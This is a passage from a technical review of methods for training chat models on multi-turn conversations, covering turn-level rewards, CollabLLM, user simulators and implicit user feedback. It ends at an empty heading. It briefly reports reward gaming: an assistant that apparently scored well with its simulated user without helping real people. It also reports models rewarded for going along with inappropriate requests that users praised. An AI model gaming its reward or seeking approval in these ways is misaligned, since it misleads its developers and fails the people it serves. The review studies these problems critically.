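Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, don't need a judge to find the important turn. They learn a reward for each turn from the final outcome alone. Their method trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the policy and scores the $k$-th reply with the same kind of ratio that DPO uses:

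$$\rho_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_k\mid x_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x_k)}$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until $\sigma(\rho_1+\dots+\rho_K)$ predicts the outcome of the whole conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. It takes many conversations to determine how to divide the total. If conversations with an early clarifying question usually end well, the simplest way to predict this is to give such questions a high $\rho$.

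These scores correlate with outcomes, but their scale shifts during training. The normalised version of the method therefore uses them only to divide up the actual outcome $U$:

$$\text{reward for turn }k=\frac{e^{\rho_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\eta}}\;U$$

Suppose a conversation has an outcome of 0.8 and its three turns have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With $\eta=1$, the turns receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. With a very small $\eta$, the first turn would receive nearly all of the outcome, and with a very large one, the three turns would receive nearly equal shares.

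Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on three tasks with a simulated user. With one standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the normalised method did better on all three than giving every turn the full outcome: accuracy in mathematics tutoring rose from 29.1% to 32.5%, similarity to a hidden target document in a writing task from 37.4 to 44.8, and the score for medical diagnosis from 65.1 to 69.2. The paper's headline gain of 34% for tutoring is measured on a score that also penalises long replies, so much of it reflects shorter answers.

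One control divided the outcome among the turns at random. It scored 30.0% in tutoring, so knowing which turns mattered added at most a few points there. In writing, it scored 37.8, hardly better than not dividing the outcome at all. The writing result is stronger evidence that the learned rewards contained useful information.

The researchers also asked three human experts to agree on the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The normalised rewards matched 48 of the 64 choices, where chance would give about 16. Gemini 3 Pro did better, matching 58, but running such a strong AI judge throughout training would be slow and expensive. The AI judge that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline was a much smaller model.

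### Two endings from one beginning

Segment-level DPO restarts a conversation at an error that a judge has found. REFUEL, a method from Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, restarts at a random turn and needs no such judge. The current model talks to a simulated user until the conversation ends. The method then goes back to the chosen turn, has the model write a different reply, and lets that conversation run to the end too. A reward model scores both, and the policy learns from the difference:

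$$\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big]-\big[U(x_{H+1})-U(x'_{H+1})\big]\Big)^2$$

Minimising this makes the first reply more probable, relative to the second, in proportion to how much better its conversation ended.

Users still reply differently in the two branches, but everything before the chosen turn is identical, and the later differences average out. In the speech example, the question scores either 0.1 lower or 0.3 higher than the draft in a single pair. Over many pairs it averages 0.1 higher, which is the true difference. The score difference also records how much better one conversation is, which a simple judgment of the better one does not, so REFUEL would learn to ask the question where MTPO might treat the two options as tied.

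REFUEL also addresses a mismatch in ordinary training data, where another model often wrote the earlier replies. A model trained only to continue another model's conversations may do badly when it has to continue its own. Gao and colleagues tested the two ideas separately by comparing REFUEL with REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same kind of regression. They trained Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. The figures are win rates against the original 8B model in 500 conversations, as judged by GPT-4.

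| Who wrote the earlier replies in training | What training optimised | First turn | Fifth turn | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | The last reply only (REBEL) | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| The model itself | The last reply only (REBEL) | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Another model | Replies at any turn, by final score (REBEL) | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The model itself | Replies at any turn, by final score (REFUEL, first round) | 54.6% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

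This is close to the experiment missing from the previous section's studies, because it starts from one model and varies how many turns ahead the objective covers. Covering later turns added about two or three points on average, as did training on the model's own conversations. These gains are modest, and a win rate from 500 conversations has a standard error of about two points. The change over the conversation is more striking. By the fifth turn, the model in the first row had lost its advantage, while REFUEL's had grown. At that turn, REFUEL's 8B model also beat the original more often than Llama 3.1 70B did (59.4% to 55.4%), although the 70B model was better on average.

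Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with fixed user messages, which didn't depend on the model's replies. REFUEL still did best, with a win rate of 79.6% on one dataset against 73.4% for the next-best method. Some of its benefit must therefore come from preparing the model for its own later replies rather than for the user's reactions.

REFUEL also has a theoretical guarantee, but it only covers comparisons with policies whose conversations are reasonably likely to appear in training. If the model almost never asks a clarifying question, few pairs will contain one, and the method has little chance to learn that asking helps.

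### Reward models that know only the last turn

A method that learns from finished conversations depends on the quality of the scores or verdicts they receive, and the usual training data for reward models are poorly suited to scoring whole conversations. Most pairs in these datasets compare single replies or conversations that differ only in the last reply. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the reward model could add any number $f(x)$ for the shared history $x$ to both without changing the loss. Training on such pairs therefore can't determine how much a good or bad history should affect the score, and the model needs this to compare conversations that diverged at the second turn.

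Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, created pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue the beginnings of existing conversations in two branches, playing both user and assistant for up to five more turns. In the better branch, the assistant answered normally. In the worse one, it secretly changed each request into a related but different one and answered that instead. They added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and used the combined set to train a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B.

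To test it, they had a chat model write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and continued with the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained without the new data, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

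This supports the diagnosis, but Gemini generated the new data, simulated the user and judged the result. The worse branch also goes wrong at every turn, so a reward model could learn to identify it from whether each reply answers the request. These pairs don't target the harder case, where every reply looks good but the user still ends up badly served.

### Who can judge a whole conversation?

The user knows what they wanted but has experienced only one of the two conversations. An outside reader can compare both, but only slowly, and has to guess what the user wanted. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider human comparison of long conversations too expensive to supply enough training data. All the experiments in this section relied mainly on AI judges or automatic measures.

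*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models understand long dialogues, used three AI judges for 77,481 decisions on individual test items. The judges agreed 94% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.835, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One judge was more lenient than the others, but all three ranked the tested models in almost the same order. However, the judges could still share a bias, such as a preference for long drafts, that makes them disagree with users.

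There is less evidence on whether AI judges agree with people. The human checks of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro described above were small and covered turns within a conversation, not comparisons between whole conversations. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) cites earlier findings that AI judges match people better when they choose between two options than when they score one. It also warns that they can favour text in their own style, a particular concern for Education Dialogue and *MUSIC*, where Gemini judged conversations modelled on its own writing. *Hy-MultiTurn* found no significant favouritism between models of the same family, but judging specific items depends less on taste than choosing the better conversation does.

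*RankJudge* (2026) argues that researchers need to test AI judges on multi-turn conversations because skill at judging single turns doesn't reliably carry over. *InterMT* (2025) provides one test for conversations that mix text and images. People rate both the individual turns and the whole conversation, and the test measures how often an AI judge picks the same conversation as the human raters.

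## Judging a reply by the conversation it leads to

A judge who compares finished conversations can see how they turned out, but not how much each reply contributed to the outcome. Another approach scores a single reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue from it and averaging the scores of those conversations. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) call this average the multiturn-aware reward. They used it to train a model, CollabLLM, to work with a user on documents, code and mathematics problems.

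The multiturn-aware reward applies to a single reply, like a reward model's score, but it depends on how the conversation turns out, like a conversation-level preference.

### Simulating what comes next

In the notation used so far, the reward for a reply $y_h$ to the conversation $x_h$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(y_h\mid x_h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid x_h,y_h)}\big[R^*(x_h,y_h,f\mid g)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $f$ is one possible continuation, and $R^*$ is the score of the whole conversation. This is the value $Q$ that a judge with perfect foresight would give the reply, calculated for a user whose goal the trainer knows.

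The model isn't given the user's goal during training, so it has to learn from rewards calculated for users who want different things. The choice of training method therefore matters. DPO uses only which of two replies is better, not by how much. In the retirement speech example, it would treat drafting and asking as tied, and MTPO might too, even though asking has a higher average reward.

Wu and colleagues build the score of a conversation from three parts:

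$$R^*=S-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+J$$

$S$ measures task success by comparing the final product with a reference, for example by running code against tests. The middle term penalizes length, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. $J$ is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the model was. Suppose a coding session takes 1,200 tokens, produces code that passes its tests ($S=1$), and gets 0.5 from the judge. With the paper's setting for code, $\lambda=0.0005$, the penalty is 0.6 and the score is $1-0.6+0.5=0.9$. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens for code and mathematics and at 10,000 for documents.

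Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues stop after a window of $w$ further turns. They use $w=2$ and three continuations per reply, so scoring one reply takes up to six simulated turns. Wang and colleagues, who instead learn turn rewards from final outcomes, say that scoring intermediate steps by simulation takes eight to ten times as many samples. A short window can also miss relevant later turns. In the original speech session, the user doesn't mention the husband until the fourth turn, too late to affect the reward for the first draft.

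GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its instructions tell it to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and keep the chat focused on its goal. The training then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes several candidate replies, and simulation gives each one a reward.
2. The conversation continues from the best candidate, and the process repeats at the next turn. This produced 500 conversations for each of the three tasks, with about 2,300 to 2,600 turns per task.
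3. Llama 3.1 8B learns from these data, either by imitating the best replies or by DPO on pairs of better and worse ones.
4. In a further round, the model writes the candidates itself, so that the simulations show where its own replies lead.

Wu and colleagues argue that their method, CollabLLM, measures the causal effect of a reply, while earlier multi-turn methods, including REFUEL, only learn which replies tend to occur in successful conversations. This criticism seems unfair to REFUEL, which also goes back to a turn, changes the reply and continues the conversation from both versions. A clearer difference is that CollabLLM averages over several short continuations and includes the user's effort in the score.

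### The tokenizer example

In one of the paper's coding examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The user gives the function's name and its input but no other details.

The original Llama model immediately writes a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the"), none of which the user requested. The simulated user later corrects these assumptions, but the final code still handles stop words incorrectly. CollabLLM first asks which tokenizer the user wants, how to handle errors and whether the package is installed. Its final code passes all the tests, and the conversation is shorter.

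Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies in several ways. An AI judge of helpfulness rated the complete function higher, since it looks like the more thorough answer. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the function was wrong and the questions contained no code. Adding the length penalty and the interactivity rating put the questions slightly ahead. The multiturn-aware reward put them far ahead, especially with a window of two or three turns, because by then the simulated conversations included the user's answers and a working function.

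The researchers picked this single example, so it shows how the reward works but not how often it leads to the better choice.

### Results with simulated users

The main tests also used GPT-4o-mini as the user. Wu and colleagues compared CollabLLM with the original Llama 3.1 8B and with the same model prompted to ask questions and make suggestions. The table gives results for the version of CollabLLM trained with online DPO. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference, here an existing article. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity.

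| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% and interactivity by 46.3% over the prompted model, the better of the two baselines, while using 13.3% fewer tokens. These are relative gains, and the absolute gains in task performance are small. In mathematics, for instance, the gain was four percentage points, or eight more of the 200 problems, which is little more than one standard error.

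The interactivity gain is much larger, but interactivity was part of the reward. The judge's rubric also gives its top mark to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, so a model could raise this rating by asking more, whether or not the answers helped. For documents, the interactivity rating may have dominated training. If we put the average test results into the formula for $R^*$, the rating accounts for over 80% of CollabLLM's improvement over the original model. This estimate is rough because the researchers may have scaled the three parts differently in training.

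A comparison on the document task gives better evidence that looking ahead helps. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same three-part score with no simulated turns, and others with one, two or three simulated turns. The models trained with simulated turns did better on BLEU, length and interactivity, so the gain didn't come only from adding an interactivity rating to the reward.

### The study with 201 people

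Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three models for at least eight turns, without knowing which model it was.

The paper reports a 17.6% rise in satisfaction with CollabLLM. This appears to be a rise in percentage points, since 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. With roughly 67 people per model, the difference is about two standard errors, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

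People spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. However, everyone had to complete eight turns, so people may have saved time mostly by finishing each turn faster rather than by reaching a good document in fewer turns.

The participants' comments fit the intended change. One user of the original model complained that it agreed with them on almost everything. CollabLLM's users liked that it made them think of new things, though one said it asked for information they had already given.

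The study favoured a model that asks questions, because participants were instructed to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. The simulated user in training was similarly instructed to hold back details at first. The study therefore shows that people who cooperate in this way can benefit from CollabLLM, but it is weaker evidence about users who put everything in the first message or ignore questions.

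### Questions that nobody needed

CollabLLM also tended to ask clarifying questions on a task it wasn't trained on, though this had a drawback. The task, Abg-CoQA, consists of questions about short stories, and some of the questions are ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents, goes home, has dinner and is put to bed. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could mean when the family left the zoo or when the grandparents left the child.

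The version of CollabLLM trained on coding asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it also answered fewer of the clear questions directly (72.3%, down from 90.4%) and asked for unnecessary clarification on the rest.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often users' questions are ambiguous. If asking a needless clarifying question is as bad as failing to ask a necessary one, CollabLLM makes fewer mistakes than the original model only when more than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous. A needless question may well be the smaller mistake, since the user can answer it in a few words, while a wrong assumption can spoil the rest of the conversation.

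### How simulated users differ from people

The multiturn-aware reward is only as accurate as the simulated conversation it is based on. If real users wouldn't answer a question the way GPT-4o-mini does, the reward for asking it is wrong.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. Both groups worked from the same written instructions and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators.

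The simulators were mostly too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's. Only 1% of its messages were short, while 29% of people's were. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, whereas GPT-4o often politely tried another approach. A reward based on simulated continuations would therefore underestimate the harm done by a confusing question or a bad first draft.

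Simulators also tend to reveal the user's goal too early. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares simulated and real conversations and finds that real users reveal about 56% of their task in the first turn, while simulators based on GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro reveal much more. CollabLLM instructs its simulator to be vague at first, which may help, but could also make asking for details look more useful than it is.

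The average success rate can hide other errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench that GPT-4o, playing both agent and customer, had completed 50% of the time on average. With people in the United States as the customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is fairly close. But it succeeded only 39% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, and 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation. Chance may explain part of that last gap, because an agent can fail all five simulated runs of a task it is able to complete.

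The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across the difficulty levels, the average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Seshadri and colleagues studied the simulator's use in evaluation, not training, but if it were used to train a model, it would predict the effects of the model's replies less accurately for the second group.

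Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging evidence in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine models on mathematics tutoring and document writing. In tutoring, a plain GPT-4o simulator that reasoned before each message wrote 90 words per message, while people wrote 16. The researchers then gave it profiles of real users, including how much they wrote and how they gave feedback. This raised the correlation between the models' ratings in simulated and real conversations from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. Simulating a tutoring conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

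But the profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was supposed to reproduce, so the simulator may do worse with new users. A simulator good enough to rank models may also not be good enough to train one, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including exploiting simulation errors that the tested models had not been trained to exploit.

### Simulators trained on real users

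Using a stronger model as the simulator may not solve the problem. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) find that better assistants are worse at simulating users, because developers train assistants to write complete, orderly and cooperative messages. They instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model, UserLM-8b, to predict the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. When UserLM-8b simulated the user, GPT-4o's success rate on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

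A lower success rate doesn't by itself show that a simulator is realistic, because a simulated user who garbles the task also makes the task harder. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tests, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 for overall similarity to people, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o and 92.7 for one group of people measured against another. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* reports that, for most simulators trained on real conversations, between 18.6% and 50.5% of messages said nothing about the task, compared with 6.9% of real users' messages.

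An AI judge asked to pick the best simulator can reward some of the traits that make simulators unlike people. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772, partly because the simulated conversations were longer and their users more cooperative.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, evaluated user simulators by the quality of the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a Qwen2.5-14B model prompted to role-play a person with a given goal, much like the simulator in CollabLLM. Another was the same 14B model after training on real users' messages. AI judges scored each complete conversation.

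With the role-playing simulator, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 during training. But when 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred its replies to the untrained model's 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable gain. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained model and 57.3% with the first assistant. The first assistant had apparently learned to score well with its simulator without becoming more useful to people.

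The researchers also used WildBench, a test based on real users' requests, to try several ways of improving the simulators. The figures are win rates against the untrained assistant.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, starting from real opening messages | 59.9% |
| The same, with varied personalities | 61.3% |
| The same, with a larger and newer model | 63.3% |
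| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |
| Larger model trained on real users' messages | 75.0% |

The advantage of training on real users' messages was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on adapting to the user. Together with UserLM-8b's results, this suggests that a simulator that sometimes departs from its script can still be better for training than one that follows it closely.

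Suh and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about CollabLLM, but it doesn't overturn the study with 201 people. They gave each whole conversation one score instead of simulating the consequences of each reply, and they used a different model and reward. The people in their study also chose between two replies at every turn, which, like other judgements of single replies, could favour a finished draft over a question that would have helped later. A fairer test of CollabLLM would keep its method and change only the simulator, then ask people to judge whole sessions.

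### A user with one fixed goal

A simulator whose goal never changes can't represent users who change what they want, even if it writes exactly like a person. CollabLLM's simulated writer has one goal document, which defines what the user would find satisfactory from the first message to the last. Wu and colleagues say that the design reflects users with "evolving needs", but the simulated user only reveals more of the same goal as the conversation goes on. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption explicit in their formal description, where each user has a hidden goal and the model's replies can affect what the user writes but not what they want.

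Suppose the goal document in the retirement speech example is a light speech, and the user decides halfway through that it should be serious. The task score would still compare the final draft with the light speech, so a model that followed the new request would lose points. The simulator would rarely make such a request, though, because its instructions keep it focused on the original goal. The model would therefore get little practice at telling a new wish from a detail the user had forgotten to mention.

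Tests of simulators can further strengthen the assumption that a user's goal stays fixed. Naous and colleagues check whether a simulated user sticks to its original request when the assistant suggests something else, and count accepting the suggestion as a failure. This makes sense for measuring whether an assistant can complete a set task, but a real person who asks for a funny speech may change their mind after hearing a good idea for a moving one.

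## What users' follow-up messages reveal, and how models learn from them

A company that runs a popular chat model can use logs of what real people wrote after each reply instead of simulating users. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, estimate that only 1–3% of users rate replies, and warn that these ratings tend to be extreme. Many more users react in their next message, like the user in the retirement speech example who writes that the draft is too formal. Such a reaction is implicit feedback, which is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what users write or do next, as opposed to a rating they are asked for.

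### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort these messages into five kinds:

- Rephrasing: the user asks for the same thing again, in the same words or different ones.
- Pointing out an error with a correction: "No, I wanted a speech, not a letter."
- Pointing out an error without a correction: "That's wrong."
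- Asking for clarification: the user asks about something they expected the reply to cover, as in "Are you sure that's short enough?"
- Praise: "Thanks, that's great."

All but praise count as negative, although a request for clarification often means that the reply was on the right track.

Even the speech session is hard to classify. "Too formal" points out an error and more or less gives the correction, and "Better, thanks" is weak praise. But the request for a serious tone could be a correction of the second draft or a new request, and the user's silence at the end fits none of the five kinds.

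### How often users give feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models. They set aside the offensive and non-English ones and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations. Of these cases, 37 were rephrasings, 31 pointed out an error (18 with a correction), 24 asked for clarification, and 9 were praise. The imbalance makes sense because users may get a better answer by correcting a model but not by thanking it.

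Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, went further and labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. They later dropped one of the LMSYS conversations as faulty. The table shows how many user messages contained feedback.

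| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Almost all of this feedback was negative. The table doesn't show how common feedback is in general, because the LMSYS conversations Liu and colleagues selected were those in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. If the other 146 conversations really had none, including them lowers the share of second messages with feedback from 58% to about 19%.

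The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but the sample was small and its conversations were unusually long. They average about six user messages each, while multi-turn conversations in WildChat as a whole seem to average fewer than four. The 86 messages in the last row also come from at most 29 conversations, so one person who kept revising a story could account for many of them.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Excluding opening requests, 36% of messages revised or commented on the earlier request, 7% repeated it without comment, under 2% were praise, and 55% were new requests. The first three categories are feedback and total about 45%, compared with 92% in Liu and colleagues' smaller WildChat sample.

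Jin and colleagues also found that revisions and comments made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. However, their prompt asked GPT-4o to compare each message with an earlier request without showing it the model's reply, so GPT-4o could easily count the next step of a task as feedback. In one example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then asks how different social classes see it. Jin and colleagues treat the second question as feedback on the first answer, but it could just as well come from a satisfied user who wants to know more. Long conversations clearly contain a lot of revision, but the measured rate depends on how one distinguishes a complaint from a next step.

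Human annotators agree fairly consistently on what counts as feedback. Two of Liu and colleagues' annotators reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.70 on whether a message was feedback and 0.60 on its kind. Automatic detection was much worse. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Its accuracy was 42%, while a program that labelled every message as feedback would have scored about 83%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a different model, Mixtral, on their own sample. It found 58% of the feedback, and 43% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

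Current models would probably do better. But researchers need automatic labels to train on thousands of conversations, and several of the experiments below rely on labels from models of that earlier generation.

### Why a follow-up is hard to interpret

Follow-up messages come only from people who stay. Suppose 100 users get the same reply and 60 of them like it. Of these, 54 leave without writing, and 6 say thanks or ask for something else. Of the 40 who dislike the reply, 20 complain and 20 leave without writing. The log then contains 26 follow-up messages, 20 of which are complaints, so a reply that most people liked looks like a failure. The log also doesn't show which 20 of the 74 people who left were dissatisfied.

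These numbers are invented, but the selection they illustrate happens at every turn. Jin and colleagues say praise is rare because satisfied users end the conversation. By the fifth turn, most remaining users still want something, so the high rate of feedback there doesn't show that the model's replies were getting worse.

Later feedback is also harder to match to a reply. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback is about the most recent reply, but note that a user may want to revise an earlier one. In the speech session, the user asks for a serious tone just after the model's one-line acknowledgement. A program that followed this assumption would treat the request as criticism of the acknowledgement. It would still count "Better, thanks" as approval of the second draft, even though the user now wants to change that draft.

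Praise has a different problem, because users may praise a reply that the model shouldn't have given. Liu and colleagues scored the toxicity of users' requests with an automatic tool and found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the examples they read, users thanked the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, some users praised the model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. The effect was small, and its size is uncertain because the praise detector often mislabelled messages as praise. Still, a developer who rewards every reply that gets a "thank you" would reward some of these replies, and could end up training the model to win users' approval.

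### Using only whether the user was pleased

The simplest way to learn from follow-ups is to make praised replies more probable and criticised ones less probable, ignoring the rest of what the user wrote. In their main experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three base models on 8,448 praised replies and no criticised ones. A human annotator preferred the trained models' replies to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But a base model can only continue a text, so training on almost any sensible replies would probably have helped.

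Liu and colleagues tested training on both praise and complaints with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from individual replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs. They also tested whether the content of a complaint is useful. For each request whose reply drew a complaint, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new reply, either from the request alone or from the request, the original reply and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of these replies. As a control, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's replies to random requests.

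They used two tests. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-turn questions written by people, scored from 1 to 10. WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users, and its scores can be negative. The table gives the results for training on WildChat conversations.

| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
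| Praise and complaints only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO hardly changed Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and lowered it on WildBench. It helped Mistral, which started with a very low score, but much less than imitating GPT-4o-mini did.

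Seeing the complaint made the training data better for MT-Bench but worse for WildBench. With LMSYS conversations, it again hurt both models on WildBench, but on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna and made no difference to Mistral. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the untrained model's with both sets of conversations.

### A reply to a request the user hadn't made yet

Information about what the user wanted can make training worse if the prompt in the training example leaves it out. In the speech example, GPT-4o-mini writes a casual speech after seeing "too formal", but the training example pairs this speech with the original request, which doesn't mention tone. A model trained on this example learns to write casual speeches for everyone who asks for a speech, including people who would have liked the formal one.

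A complaint like "I asked for under 200 words and this is 400" is different, because it only repeats part of the request. Training on the corrected reply teaches the model to follow instructions more closely, which should help with other users too. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. One user in Jin and colleagues' examples asks for "a 2000 word essay" and then complains, "i said 2000 + word", though the request didn't say that 2000 was a minimum.

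Liu and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain their results. WildBench requests are mostly clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

They also had a reward model compare two GPT-4o-mini replies to the same WildChat request, one written with the user's complaint as input and one without. Given only the request, the reward model preferred the reply written with the complaint just 9% of the time, which is unsurprising because that reply may address a wish that isn't in the request. Given the complaint as well, it still preferred that reply only 44% of the time. This may be because the user had complained about a weaker model's reply, and the reply GPT-4o-mini wrote without the complaint may not have had the same fault.

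### Rewriting and filtering

Jin and colleagues got better results from complaints with a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). The model rewrites its reply using the user's follow-up, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model also receives a short summary of the user's preferences, taken from their past conversations, so it can learn that a style suits a particular user and not everyone.

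They trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users. To avoid training on OpenAI's text, they kept the users' messages but had Llama write new versions of the assistant's replies. The follow-ups are real, but users wrote them in response to the original replies, which the training data no longer contains.

The main test used held-out WildChat conversations. At each turn, OpenAI's o3 read a summary of what the user liked and chose between the model's reply and the original ChatGPT reply. The table compares the method with a version in which the model wrote a new reply without seeing the first attempt or the follow-up. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard tests without user histories, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

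| Model | Held-out users | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Trained on rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites using the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement came without the follow-ups. Including them added 5.7 points on the test with held-out users but hardly anything on the standard tests.

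Much of the gain seems to come from filtering the data with a reward model. This removed any rewrite that the model scored lower than the original, along with pairs that looked unreliable for other reasons. Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones with filtering, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. So the method learns partly from users and partly from a reward model trained on ordinary preference data.

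Human judges also preferred the trained model to the original Llama. Ten people each compared 50 pairs of replies and chose the trained model's 72.6% of the time. But they didn't compare it with the version trained on rewrites from scratch, so the result doesn't show how much the follow-ups contributed.

Jin and colleagues also tried feedback on mathematics. Simulated users, whose comments came from careful human labels of each step, pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without giving the right answer. Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But real users are often wrong about where a mistake is, or don't notice it.

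### Comparing probabilities with and without the follow-up

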